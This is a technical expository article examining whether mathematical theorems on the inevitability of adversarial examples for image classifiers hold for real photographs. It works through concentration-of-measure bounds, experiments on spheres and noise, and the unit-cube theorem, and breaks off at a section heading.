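# Do proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable apply to real images?

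## What the theorems claim and what it takes to apply them to images

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, give it the wrong label. In photographs the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2013, as did Battista Biggio and colleagues, working separately. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks soon broke most of them. By 2018 several groups of theorists were asking whether any defence could work. That year and the next, they published inevitability theorems, which prove that every classifier in a stated class has adversarial examples for most inputs from a stated distribution. The distributions are idealized, and some of the theorems cover only classifiers that make an appreciable number of mistakes.

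The theorems assume distributions chosen for mathematical convenience, such as points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, or random Gaussian vectors. Photographs don't follow any of these distributions. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved one of the theorems in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, and wrote that neither their result nor the others then available covered the distributions that generate images or voices. The theorems apply to photographs only if the idealized distribution can be connected to the real one, and most of the difficulty is in making that connection.

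### Images as points, changes as distances

A digital image is a list of n numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey-scale picture and three for a colour picture. Dividing by the largest possible value puts every number between 0 and 1, so the image is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube, [0,1]ⁿ. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, so n = 3,072.

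A classifier labels every point of this cube, including the vast majority, which look like television static. It therefore divides the cube into regions, one per class. The theorems assume almost nothing else about the classifier. It can be a neural network, a lookup table or a person, and its regions can have any shape that has a well-defined volume.

There are three common ways to measure the distance between an image x and the new point x′ an attacker moves it to. The ℓ0 distance is the number of values that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. For an image with n values, an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows an ℓ2 distance of up to ε√n, because the attacker may change every value by ε.

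Comparing changes to images of different resolutions requires a measure that does not grow with the number of pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean squared error (MSE), which is ε²/n for a change of ℓ2 size ε. The cube's diameter, the distance between opposite corners, is √n, so the square root of the MSE, ε/√n, is the size of the change as a fraction of that diameter.

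Researchers who test defences on CIFAR-10 usually let the attacker change an image by up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) illustrate their theorem with an ℓ2 change of 10 to larger images. The table assumes these are 224 × 224 colour images, the usual input size for the network they attacked. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that the attacks they ran typically had a mean squared error (MSE) of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

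| Setting | n | Diameter √n | ℓ2 size | Share of diameter | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, used in full on every value | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 3.1% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 224 × 224 colour picture, ℓ2 change of 10 | 150,528 | 388 | 10 | 2.6% | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 400 × 400 colour picture, MSE of 10⁻⁴ | 480,000 | 693 | 6.9 | 1.0% | 10⁻⁴ |
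| 400 × 400 colour picture, MSE of 10⁻⁶ | 480,000 | 693 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ |

These figures matter because a theorem may hold for images and still be of little use. For example, a proof that every classifier fails within an ℓ2 distance of 10 does not rule out a classifier that withstands every change of size 0.5.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Write h(x) for the classifier's label and c(x) for the true one. Everyone agrees that the label h(x′) of the altered image must be in some way wrong, but papers differ on what to compare it with. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the literature into three definitions:

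- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier mislabels the new image;
- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's label for the new image differs from its label for the old one;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the classifier's label for the new image differs from the true label of the old one.

For most practical purposes, the choice among the three conditions makes no difference. If the classifier is right about x and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, then h(x) = c(x) = c(x′) and the three conditions are the same. Benchmarks for image classifiers make both assumptions, but the theorems can't, because they cover every classifier and, in some cases, every possible assignment of true labels.

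A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition, because it never mislabels a point. It may have many under the other two definitions, because when h and c are the same function, both conditions reduce to c(x′) ≠ c(x), meaning that the true label has changed. For example, if an attacker adds a few strokes to a handwritten 3 and makes it an 8, the perfect classifier correctly labels the result an 8, but the result is still an adversarial example under both definitions.

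A rule's prediction can also be hard to change even when errors are easy to cause. Diochnos and colleagues studied a toy problem where inputs are strings of random bits and the true label is "yes" when certain chosen bits all equal 1. Suppose the true label depends on 2 bits, and the learned rule requires those 2 and 48 others. By their formulas, an attacker must flip 25 bits on average to change the rule's prediction, which looks like excellent robustness. Yet at most 3 flips bring an input into the error region, because the attacker can set the 2 bits that matter to 1, making the true label "yes" while the rule still predicts "no".

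"Inevitable" therefore means different things in different theorems. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), Diochnos and colleagues, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) all use the error-region definition, and their theorems concern only imperfect classifiers. The artificial data in *Adversarial Spheres* lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1.0 and 1.3, and *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that a classifier can separate them without error. The theorem in *Adversarial Spheres* establishes a link between a classifier's error rate and its vulnerability.

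*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) defines an adversarial example by a change in the classifier's prediction. Under this definition, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, but one that answers "cat" to every input cannot, because its prediction never changes. Theorems of this kind therefore need a condition ensuring that the classifier does not give nearly all inputs the same label.

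Shafahi and colleagues compare the new label with the class that produced x, which is the corrupted-instance comparison (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list it under prediction change). Their theorem holds for every way of dividing up the cube, including the division that human judgement makes, so it covers perfect classifiers too. If it applied to photographs at some tiny distance, then in every class except perhaps one, some change of that size would alter what people see in most of the photographs.

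All of these theorems prove that a nearby adversarial example exists, but they do not establish how much computation an attacker would need to find it.

### Why a large set is close to almost everything

The proofs all use the same geometric fact. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set A holds half the probability, then the points within distance ε of A hold nearly all of it, even when ε is small. These points, which include A itself, are called the ε-expansion of A.

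The concentration function measures how far a given distribution has this property. For a distribution μ it is

α(ε) = 1 − inf { μ(ε-expansion of A) : μ(A) ≥ ½ },

the largest probability that can remain outside the ε-expansion of a set with probability at least one half. If α(ε) is 0.01, then 99% of the probability lies within ε of every such set, whatever its shape. A distribution is concentrated when α falls quickly towards zero. In this sense the word has nothing to do with probability packed into a small volume. That second property is localization, and it tends to undermine the theorems rather than support them.

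An isoperimetric inequality is one way to bound α. It is a lower limit on how fast the ε-expansion of any set of a given size must grow, and one usually proves it by finding the set that grows slowest. On the sphere the slowest set of half the area is a half-sphere. Shafahi and colleagues use the following bound, with distances along the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions: the ε-expansion of a half-sphere covers at least

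1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the total area. The pole opposite the half-sphere is π/2, or about 1.57, away from it in every dimension. What changes with n is how much of the area lies anywhere near the pole.

| n | Share of the sphere within 0.1 of a half-sphere, from the bound | Distance at which the bound reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% (the half-sphere alone is 50%) | 0.96 |
| 100 | 62% | 0.29 |
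| 3,072 | more than 99.9999% | 0.052 |

At a distance of 0.1, the bound is useless in ten dimensions, but at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 picture it guarantees that all but about one part in seven million of the sphere lies within that distance of the half-sphere. This is because the squares of a point's n coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, which is 0.018 when n = 3,072. The half-sphere ends where one particular coordinate is zero, and that coordinate is close to zero for almost every point on the sphere.

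Papers state the resulting distances on different scales, so their figures can look contradictory. Mahloujifar and colleagues explain that a perturbation of order 1/√n in a space of diameter about 1 is equivalent to one of order √n in a space of diameter n, such as strings of n bits where distance is the number of flipped bits. In the unit cube with ℓ2 distance, which has diameter √n, the equivalent perturbation stays the same size as n grows. In all three cases the perturbation shrinks like 1/√n as a fraction of the diameter, so in the cube the MSE shrinks like 1/n.

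### The common form of the proofs

The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is the easiest to follow. Each class c has its own probability density on the sphere, and V_c is the highest value of that density relative to the uniform density. The uniform distribution is the reference measure, the idealized distribution for which the isoperimetric inequality holds.

The first step is to find a set that covers at least half of the sphere. At most one class can cover more than half, whatever the classifier. For every other class c, the points not labeled c form such a set.

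The second step expands the set of points with labels other than c to include every point within ε of it. By the half-sphere bound, the expanded set covers all but at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. The remaining points form the safe set, and only they can have the label c and keep it under every change of size up to ε.

The third step accounts for how the data are distributed. The safe set has a tiny area, but images of class c might be concentrated in it. Their density is at most V_c times the uniform density, so the probability that an image of class c is safe is at most V_c times the area of the safe set. With probability at least 1 minus this bound, the classifier either mislabels the image or has an adversarial example within ε of it.

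With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the safe set has an area of at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If V_c is 1,000, the theorem still guarantees that more than 99.98% of the class is vulnerable, so moderate departures from uniformity do little to weaken the result. But once V_c passes about 7.4 million, the bound on the vulnerable share falls below zero and becomes uninformative. Densities this high are easy to reach in high dimensions. For example, if a class is spread evenly over the part of the sphere where 23 chosen coordinates out of 3,072 are positive, its V_c is 2²³, or about 8.4 million.

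The theorems about imperfect classifiers start from the error set, the inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, which usually has a probability much smaller than half. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore expand it twice. If the error set has a probability greater than α(b₁), its b₁-expansion must hold more than half the probability. Otherwise, the points outside that expansion would make up at least half, and their own b₁-expansion would miss at most α(b₁), so it would contain part of the error set. Some point outside the error set's expansion would then lie within b₁ of an error, which is a contradiction. The second expansion, by b₂, starts from more than half and leaves out at most α(b₂). On the 3,072-dimensional sphere, the half-sphere bound makes b₁ and b₂ about 0.052 each when the error rate is 1% and the target is 99%. For a classifier with 1% error, 99% of all points therefore lie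 within roughly 0.10 of a mistake.

The five results differ mainly in where the reference measure comes from and in how the proof gets from there to the data.

| Theorem | Starting set | Reference measure | Link to the data | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | error set | uniform on a sphere | the data are uniform on concentric spheres | error region |
| Diochnos and colleagues | error set | uniform on strings of n bits | the data are random bits | error region |
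| Mahloujifar and colleagues | error set | any concentrated distribution, product measures among them | the data follow that distribution | error region |
| Shafahi and colleagues | everything outside one class's region | uniform on the sphere or the cube | a cap on the density of each class | corrupted instance |
| Fawzi and colleagues | the regions of the other classes | Gaussian random vectors | a smooth function turns the vectors into images | prediction change |

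In the first three rows the third step is trivial, because the data follow the reference measure by assumption. For images, that assumption must be replaced. One could show that the distribution of images is itself concentrated, in which case the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues would apply directly to any classifier with enough error. They suggested this approach and left the question open. The last two rows start from an idealized measure and then connect it to the data, so that connection is the part to examine.

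### What follows when an assumption fails

An inevitability theorem has the form "if the data satisfy these conditions, every classifier is vulnerable". So a classifier that withstands changes of the relevant size would prove that the data violate at least one condition. But if the data violate a condition, we can't infer from the theorem whether classifiers are vulnerable.

When classes are too concentrated for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to guarantee vulnerability, a robust classifier may or may not exist. An artificial example with two classes on the 3,072-dimensional sphere shows both outcomes. The first k coordinates are all positive in class A and all negative in class B, and each class is uniform over its own piece. For k = 23, the density of each class is 8.4 million times the uniform density on the whole sphere, and at ε = 0.1 the theorem's lower bound on the vulnerable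 share is −0.13, which guarantees nothing. Yet about 87% of the points in class A lie within 0.1 of points in class B, so any classifier that labels class B correctly is vulnerable at all of them. For k = 400, the bound is far lower still, but a robust classifier exists. It adds up the 400 coordinates and uses the sign of the sum, and practically every point lies more than 0.25 from its boundary.

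With real photographs, it is also possible that a robust classifier exists but current training methods do not find it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube several image classes occupy, put the resulting densities into the cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, and obtained a bound below zero. They concluded that theory alone was "inconclusive" for such data. They then attacked trained networks on photographs of vegetable seeds. At every resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, changes with an MSE below 0.001 were enough to fool each of 16 models on at least 90% of the pictures. The theorem does not explain why these models are vulnerable, and the experiment cannot settle whether a different classifier would do better. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), similarly concludes that the sphere argument by itself probably does not explain the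 adversarial examples found in practice.

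## Error rate and distance to the nearest error, on spheres and around noisy images

The simplest inevitability theorem concerns points on two concentric spheres, not images. It comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. A classifier must tell whether a random point comes from the sphere of radius 1 or the sphere of radius 1.3, which are equally likely.

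A short rule classifies every point correctly by labelling it "inner" if its distance from the centre, called its norm, is below 1.15. A change of ℓ2 length ε alters the norm by at most ε, so no change shorter than 0.15 can alter the label of any point on either sphere, however large n is. No theorem can therefore show that every classifier on this dataset is vulnerable at smaller distances. Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem about classifiers that make mistakes.

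### The cap argument

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier mislabels, μ the share of that sphere that E covers, and d(E) the average ℓ2 distance from a random point of the sphere to the nearest point of E. For any classifier that gets at least half of the inner sphere right, the theorem is

d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The O notation omits a constant factor, which is close to 1 when μ is small and n is large.

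The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality that Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman published in 1977. It implies that, among error sets of a given size, the one farthest from typical points is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. We can take the cap to be all points whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold t. On a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the first coordinate of a random point behaves almost like a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. So a cap that covers a share μ of the sphere begins at about t = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so a move of length t is roughly enough to bring it into the cap.

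With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, t is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a step of 0.10 cannot move a point from one class to the other. The nearby error is a misclassified point on the same sphere as the starting point.

The result is hard to picture because caps behave differently in three dimensions, where a cap with 1% of the sphere's area reaches only 11.5° from its pole and most of the sphere is far from the cap. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area reaches 84° from its pole, which is 6° short of the equator. Nearly all points on the sphere lie close to the equator, so they are also close to the cap.

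Gilmer and colleagues checked the approximation by sampling a million points and measuring their distances to a cap. The results closely matched Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. The proof sketch in their appendix has an extra factor of √2, which their plotted curve omits. The figures below use the formula without that factor.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error, n = 500 | The same, n = 3,072 |
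|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.086 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error very slowly. In 500 dimensions, a classifier with 1% error would have to make about 6,000 times fewer mistakes to double that distance. In 3,072 dimensions, the average distance is still at most 0.11 for a classifier that makes one error in a billion, while the norm rule, which makes none, stays correct under every change of up to 0.15.

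The inequality also limits how far most errors can be from a correctly labelled point. The correctly labelled points form a very large set, so its ε-expansion contains most of the errors. With n = 500 and 1% error, at least 97% of the mislabelled points lie within 0.05 of a correctly labelled one. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that on this dataset adversarial examples are not a special class of input. Almost any error is a small change away from some correctly classified point, so a detector has no feature it could use to distinguish adversarial examples from other errors.

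### What trained networks did on the spheres

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance, so a real network's errors could be much closer. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on the problem with n = 500, using 50 million different points. The trained network made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere.

To look for errors that random testing missed, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves the input in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss. After each step they rescaled the point to put it back on its sphere. Staying on the sphere keeps the true label certain and tests the popular idea that adversarial examples exist only off the data distribution. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point.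 By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The network made no mistakes in 10 million draws, so its error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 10 million. An error set of that size could lie 0.22 away on average, so this network's errors were closer than its error rate required. The true average distance may be even smaller, because PGD does not always find the nearest error.

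The effect disappeared in low dimensions. When the researchers repeated the training with n at 10, 20 and so on up to 90, the attack eventually failed to find any errors, though this does not prove that there were none. At n = 100, it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7, which is not a small change because it is more than twice the gap between the spheres.

A simpler network shows where such errors can come from. Its hidden units square their inputs, and its output reduces to

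α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is the input after a rotation. The decision boundary is therefore an ellipsoid, and the network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients α lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Trained on the same unlimited supply of points, it reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. Trained on only a million points, it again made no mistakes on 10 million test points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The paper gives the number of wrong coefficients as 325 in one place and 394 in another, and the estimated error rate as 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.

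The network does this by averaging. At a random point the squared coordinates are all of similar size, so coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. If an attacker moves a point on the inner sphere towards the axes whose coefficients are too large, the errors no longer cancel out. Averaging also lets a network ignore much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that with n = 2,000, a rule that uses only 38% of the coordinates could have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

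They also started the squaring network at a perfect solution and continued training it. The average loss on test data fell further, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack found adversarial examples again. Training moved the network away from a robust solution because the training objective measures average performance, not worst-case performance.

The largest experiment compared 60 networks with the theoretical limit. It covered the two architectures already described and one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Training sets ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Several times during training, the researchers estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and its average distance to an error from 100 attacks. In all three architectures, the average distance was close to the greatest possible for the measured error rate.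 A few networks appeared slightly better than the limit allows because of noise and attacks that missed the nearest error. Networks trained on 10,000 points or more eventually made too few errors to measure, so the comparison omits their later stages of training.

So networks with measurable error on this dataset could gain almost no robustness except by making fewer mistakes. Whether this result carries over from spheres to images depends on how much the proof relies on properties specific to spheres.

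### What the proof takes from the sphere

The cap argument needs the data to cover the sphere evenly. Suppose 1% of the data sat in a tight cluster at one pole, with the rest spread as before. A classifier that mislabeled exactly that cluster would still have an error rate of 1%, but a typical point would be about 1.4 away from the nearest error.

The argument also depends on rotational symmetry. On a sphere every direction is alike, so two caps of equal size are equally far from typical points. Gilmer and colleagues showed that this fails badly for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey-scale pixels. Digit images vary a great deal along a few directions of the 784-dimensional space and very little along most others. The researchers placed a flat cut across the direction of greatest variation so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. They treated everything beyond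 the cut as a hypothetical error set and measured it on the test images.

| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Average ℓ2 distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a cut along the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Beyond a cut along a direction of low variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Network trained by Madry and colleagues to resist attacks | 1.4% | 5.0 |

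The first row shows that no theorem can place every error set of 1% within an average distance smaller than 6.59 on MNIST. An ordinary network's errors are at about a fifth of that distance, so its error rate alone cannot explain its vulnerability. The fourth row supports the same conclusion, because that network makes twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one, yet they are almost four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance for that network to be somewhat below 5.0, since attacks can miss nearby errors.

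The imaginary error set belongs to no trained classifier, and nobody has shown that training could produce it. A theorem with further assumptions about the classifier might still give a smaller distance. Gilmer and colleagues also thought a similar result plausible for stretched Gaussian distributions, as long as the data vary widely in enough directions. Later researchers went beyond a single cut and searched image datasets much more thoroughly for the most distant error sets.

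Finally, the errors must have positive probability on the data sphere. The norm rule does not meet this condition, so the result does not apply to it. Errors elsewhere in space add nothing to μ. For example, the first network confidently assigned some points of norm greater than 2 to the inner sphere, but the data never include such points.

### Gaussian noise around one image

The idealized assumption holds exactly for one distribution of real pictures, because an experimenter creates that distribution. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) took a single correctly classified photograph and added independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The possible noisy copies form a Gaussian distribution centred on the original photograph. The argument doesn't depend on how photographs in general are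 distributed. Its only assumption about content is that the noise leaves the true label unchanged.

Let μ now be the probability that the classifier mislabels a noisy copy, and E the error set as before. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell proved in 1975, gives

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So whenever μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

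−σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the result positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for μ below one half. The bound is exact when the error set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It still holds if the experimenter clips the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1, because clipping never moves two points farther apart.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. A typical noisy copy lies about σ√n from the original, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Yet for every classifier with that error rate in the noise, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23 of them, and the full inequality shows that at least 99% have one within 0.47.

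The theorem concerns the noisy copies and gives no guarantee about the clean photograph at their centre. In the CIFAR-10 case, almost all noise vectors are between 5.3 and 5.8 long, and 1% are longer than about 5.71. A hypothetical classifier that is wrong exactly on the points more than 5.71 from the photograph would have an error rate of 1% in noise. Half the noisy copies would be within 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the nearest error to the clean photograph would be 5.71 away.

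Real networks do not have error sets of this shape. Ford and colleagues tested how close five networks come to the flat-boundary case, in which the clean photograph would also lie exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. Three of the networks were for CIFAR-10 and two were for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two networks had ordinary training, two were trained on noisy images, and the fifth, for CIFAR-10, had adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack.

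Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD on every copy and took the median distance to the errors it found. They plotted these medians against the bound and judged all five networks "already close to optimal", but gave no summary figure. Since PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, the true medians may be farther below the bound than the plotted ones. The adversarially trained network had larger distances, which they attributed mostly to its lower error rate in noise.

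For the clean photographs, they found the noise level at which each network's error rate was 1% and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most test images fell near the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, toward greater robustness. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the attack found an error at only 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong class can be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

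MNIST was an exception. Ford and colleagues found that the network Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. In noise made of scattered wrong pixels, it was 27.5% against 81.4%. The network had apparently learned to round its inputs towards black or white, which cancels small changes but does not produce a flat boundary. A network can therefore be more robust than another at clean images and still be less accurate in noise. For clean photographs, the link between the two is a regularity that held for most images in five networks on two datasets.

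The theorem implies that robustness on noisy images requires a very low error rate. Even at σ = 0.6, the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before typical noisy copies can be more than 5 away from an error. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. A network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies of about 40% of test images. For each of those images, half the noisy copies must lie within 0.31 of an error.

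### Networks that withstand noise and fail under attack

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that networks that fail under attack often withstand random noise, which seems at odds with a close link between adversarial examples and errors in noise. For three datasets of small images, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. They also used two pretrained ImageNet networks. For each image, they computed the direction in which the loss rises fastest and looked for the shortest move in that direction that changed the network's answer. They then tried 2,000 random changes to the same image, scaled to a multiple of the attack's length, and counted the network as fooled on that image if any of them succeeded.

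| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled by random changes twice as long | Five times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), pairs of classes | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
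| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Figures for pairs of classes are medians over several pairs. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not compute.

Sutton and colleagues call this a paradox of apparent stability, and explain it with the same flat boundary that Ford and colleagues used. A random change spreads its length over all n directions, so a change of length L moves the image only about L/√n in any particular one. An attack spends its whole length on the direction that leads straight to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε, a random change of length up to kε crosses it with probability at most

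½(1 − 1/k²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 and changes ten times as long as the attack, this is about 1 in 10 million per attempt.

These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, because the two groups used noise of different lengths relative to the distance to the boundary. With a flat boundary, noise produces a 1% error rate only when its length is √n/2.33 times that distance, which is 24 times for a CIFAR-10 picture and 167 times for a 224 × 224 colour picture. Sutton and colleagues used noise only up to 10 times the distance, where a flat boundary would produce almost no errors. An image with no errors in 2,000 random changes may still have an error rate of about 0.15% in noise of that length. With a flat boundary in the larger picture, that rate would put the nearest error at 1/130 of the noise's length, so passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness.

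The networks failed in noise more often than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow. For CIFAR-10, such a boundary would let at most about 1 image in 5,000 fail at ten times the attack's length, but 40.6% did. For one photograph of a cat, the attack needed a change of length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 also fooled the network, an error rate of 4.15%. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it only 0.61 away. The single-direction attack may have missed a closer error, or the boundary may bend. In either case, the isoperimetric bound implies that the median distance from noisy copies of the cat to the nearest error is at most about 0.61. The noise here is drawn from a ball, which makes it nearly Gaussian in each direction when n is large.

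Sutton and colleagues also worked out when random noise would reveal a classifier's weakness. In their model, each class fills half of an n-dimensional ball, and the flat sides of the two halves face each other across a gap. If the gap has a fixed positive width, the chance that a random change of fixed length alters the label falls exponentially as n grows. If the flat sides touch, the chance stays above a positive constant. In high dimensions, typical points of a half-ball lie within about 1/√n of its flat side, and random noise moves them towards it by a similar distance. Even a modest gap is much wider than that, so it protects points from noise but does little against an attack of the same length as the noise.

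*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, similarly argues that adversarial errors must occupy a very small volume, because otherwise a few samples of random noise would find them. The paper infers this from how rarely noise succeeds and does not measure the volume. The argument is right for random changes as short as the attack, since even with a flat boundary, changes of that length almost never cause an error. But errors can become much easier to find as the changes get longer. At 24 times the attack's length, the same flat boundary in a CIFAR-10 picture puts 1% of random changes in error.

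The two groups disagree on whether training on noise helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement. Sutton and colleagues, who added noise to CIFAR-10 training images, saw little benefit and a loss of accuracy. With uniform noise of up to 0.5 on each pixel value, the network for aeroplanes and cars fell from 96.5% to 89.5% accuracy on test images, and the attack's success rate on correctly classified images fell from 86.9% to 74.4%. For birds and cats, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.5%, and the attack's success rate rose from 90.0% to 98.0%. The groups used different networks, attacks and noise, and any of these could account for the difference in their results.

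## Bounded density on the unit cube

Digital images don't lie on a sphere, but they do lie in the unit cube, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a second theorem for that setting. Each class c has a probability density on the cube. Because the cube has volume 1, a class spread evenly over all of it has density 1 everywhere. The density bound U_c is the highest value the density of class c reaches anywhere. For any class to which the classifier gives at most half of the cube's volume, a random member is either mislabelled or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

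1 − U_c · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

With U_c = 1 and ε = 1, the subtracted term is 0.0432/6.283, or 0.0069, so the guarantee covers 99.3% of the class. At least half of these points are mislabelled before any change, because the class fills the whole cube and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to it. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions n, but the cube's diameter grows with n. A change of length 1 is 1.8% of the diameter for CIFAR-10 images and 0.26% for 224 × 224 colour images.

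### The proof

No shape is known to grow slowest in the cube, as the half-sphere does on the sphere, so the proof transfers an inequality from Gaussian vectors. If z is a vector of n independent standard normal values, replacing each zᵢ with Φ(zᵢ), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below zᵢ, gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so this map shortens every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5.

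Let A be the part of the cube outside the region of class c. Its volume is at least one half, so the map sends a random Gaussian vector into A with probability at least one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the probability that the vector lies within √(2π)·ε of one that maps into A is at least Φ(√(2π)·ε), and the map sends every such vector to a point within ε of A. The remaining points, the safe set, therefore have volume at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε), which is below exp(−πε²)/(2πε) by a standard estimate for the tail of the normal distribution. As on the sphere, the share of the class that is safe is at most this volume times the density bound.

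The theorem in the paper has 2π in the exponent instead of π. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat this as a typo and use π, the value the proof gives. The error comes from the tail estimate in the appendix, which is missing a factor of ½ in the exponent. A draft that Shafahi and colleagues submitted for anonymous review has the right exponent but is missing the ε in the denominator.

The bound with the larger exponent is false as well as unproved. Suppose a classifier cuts a 3,072-dimensional cube in half according to whether a point's coordinates average more than ½. The distance from a random point to this cut is nearly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, so about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube lies more than 1.5 from the cut on a given side. The formula with 2π gives an upper limit of 7.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small. The formula with π gives 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, well above the actual fraction.

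### How high the density may be

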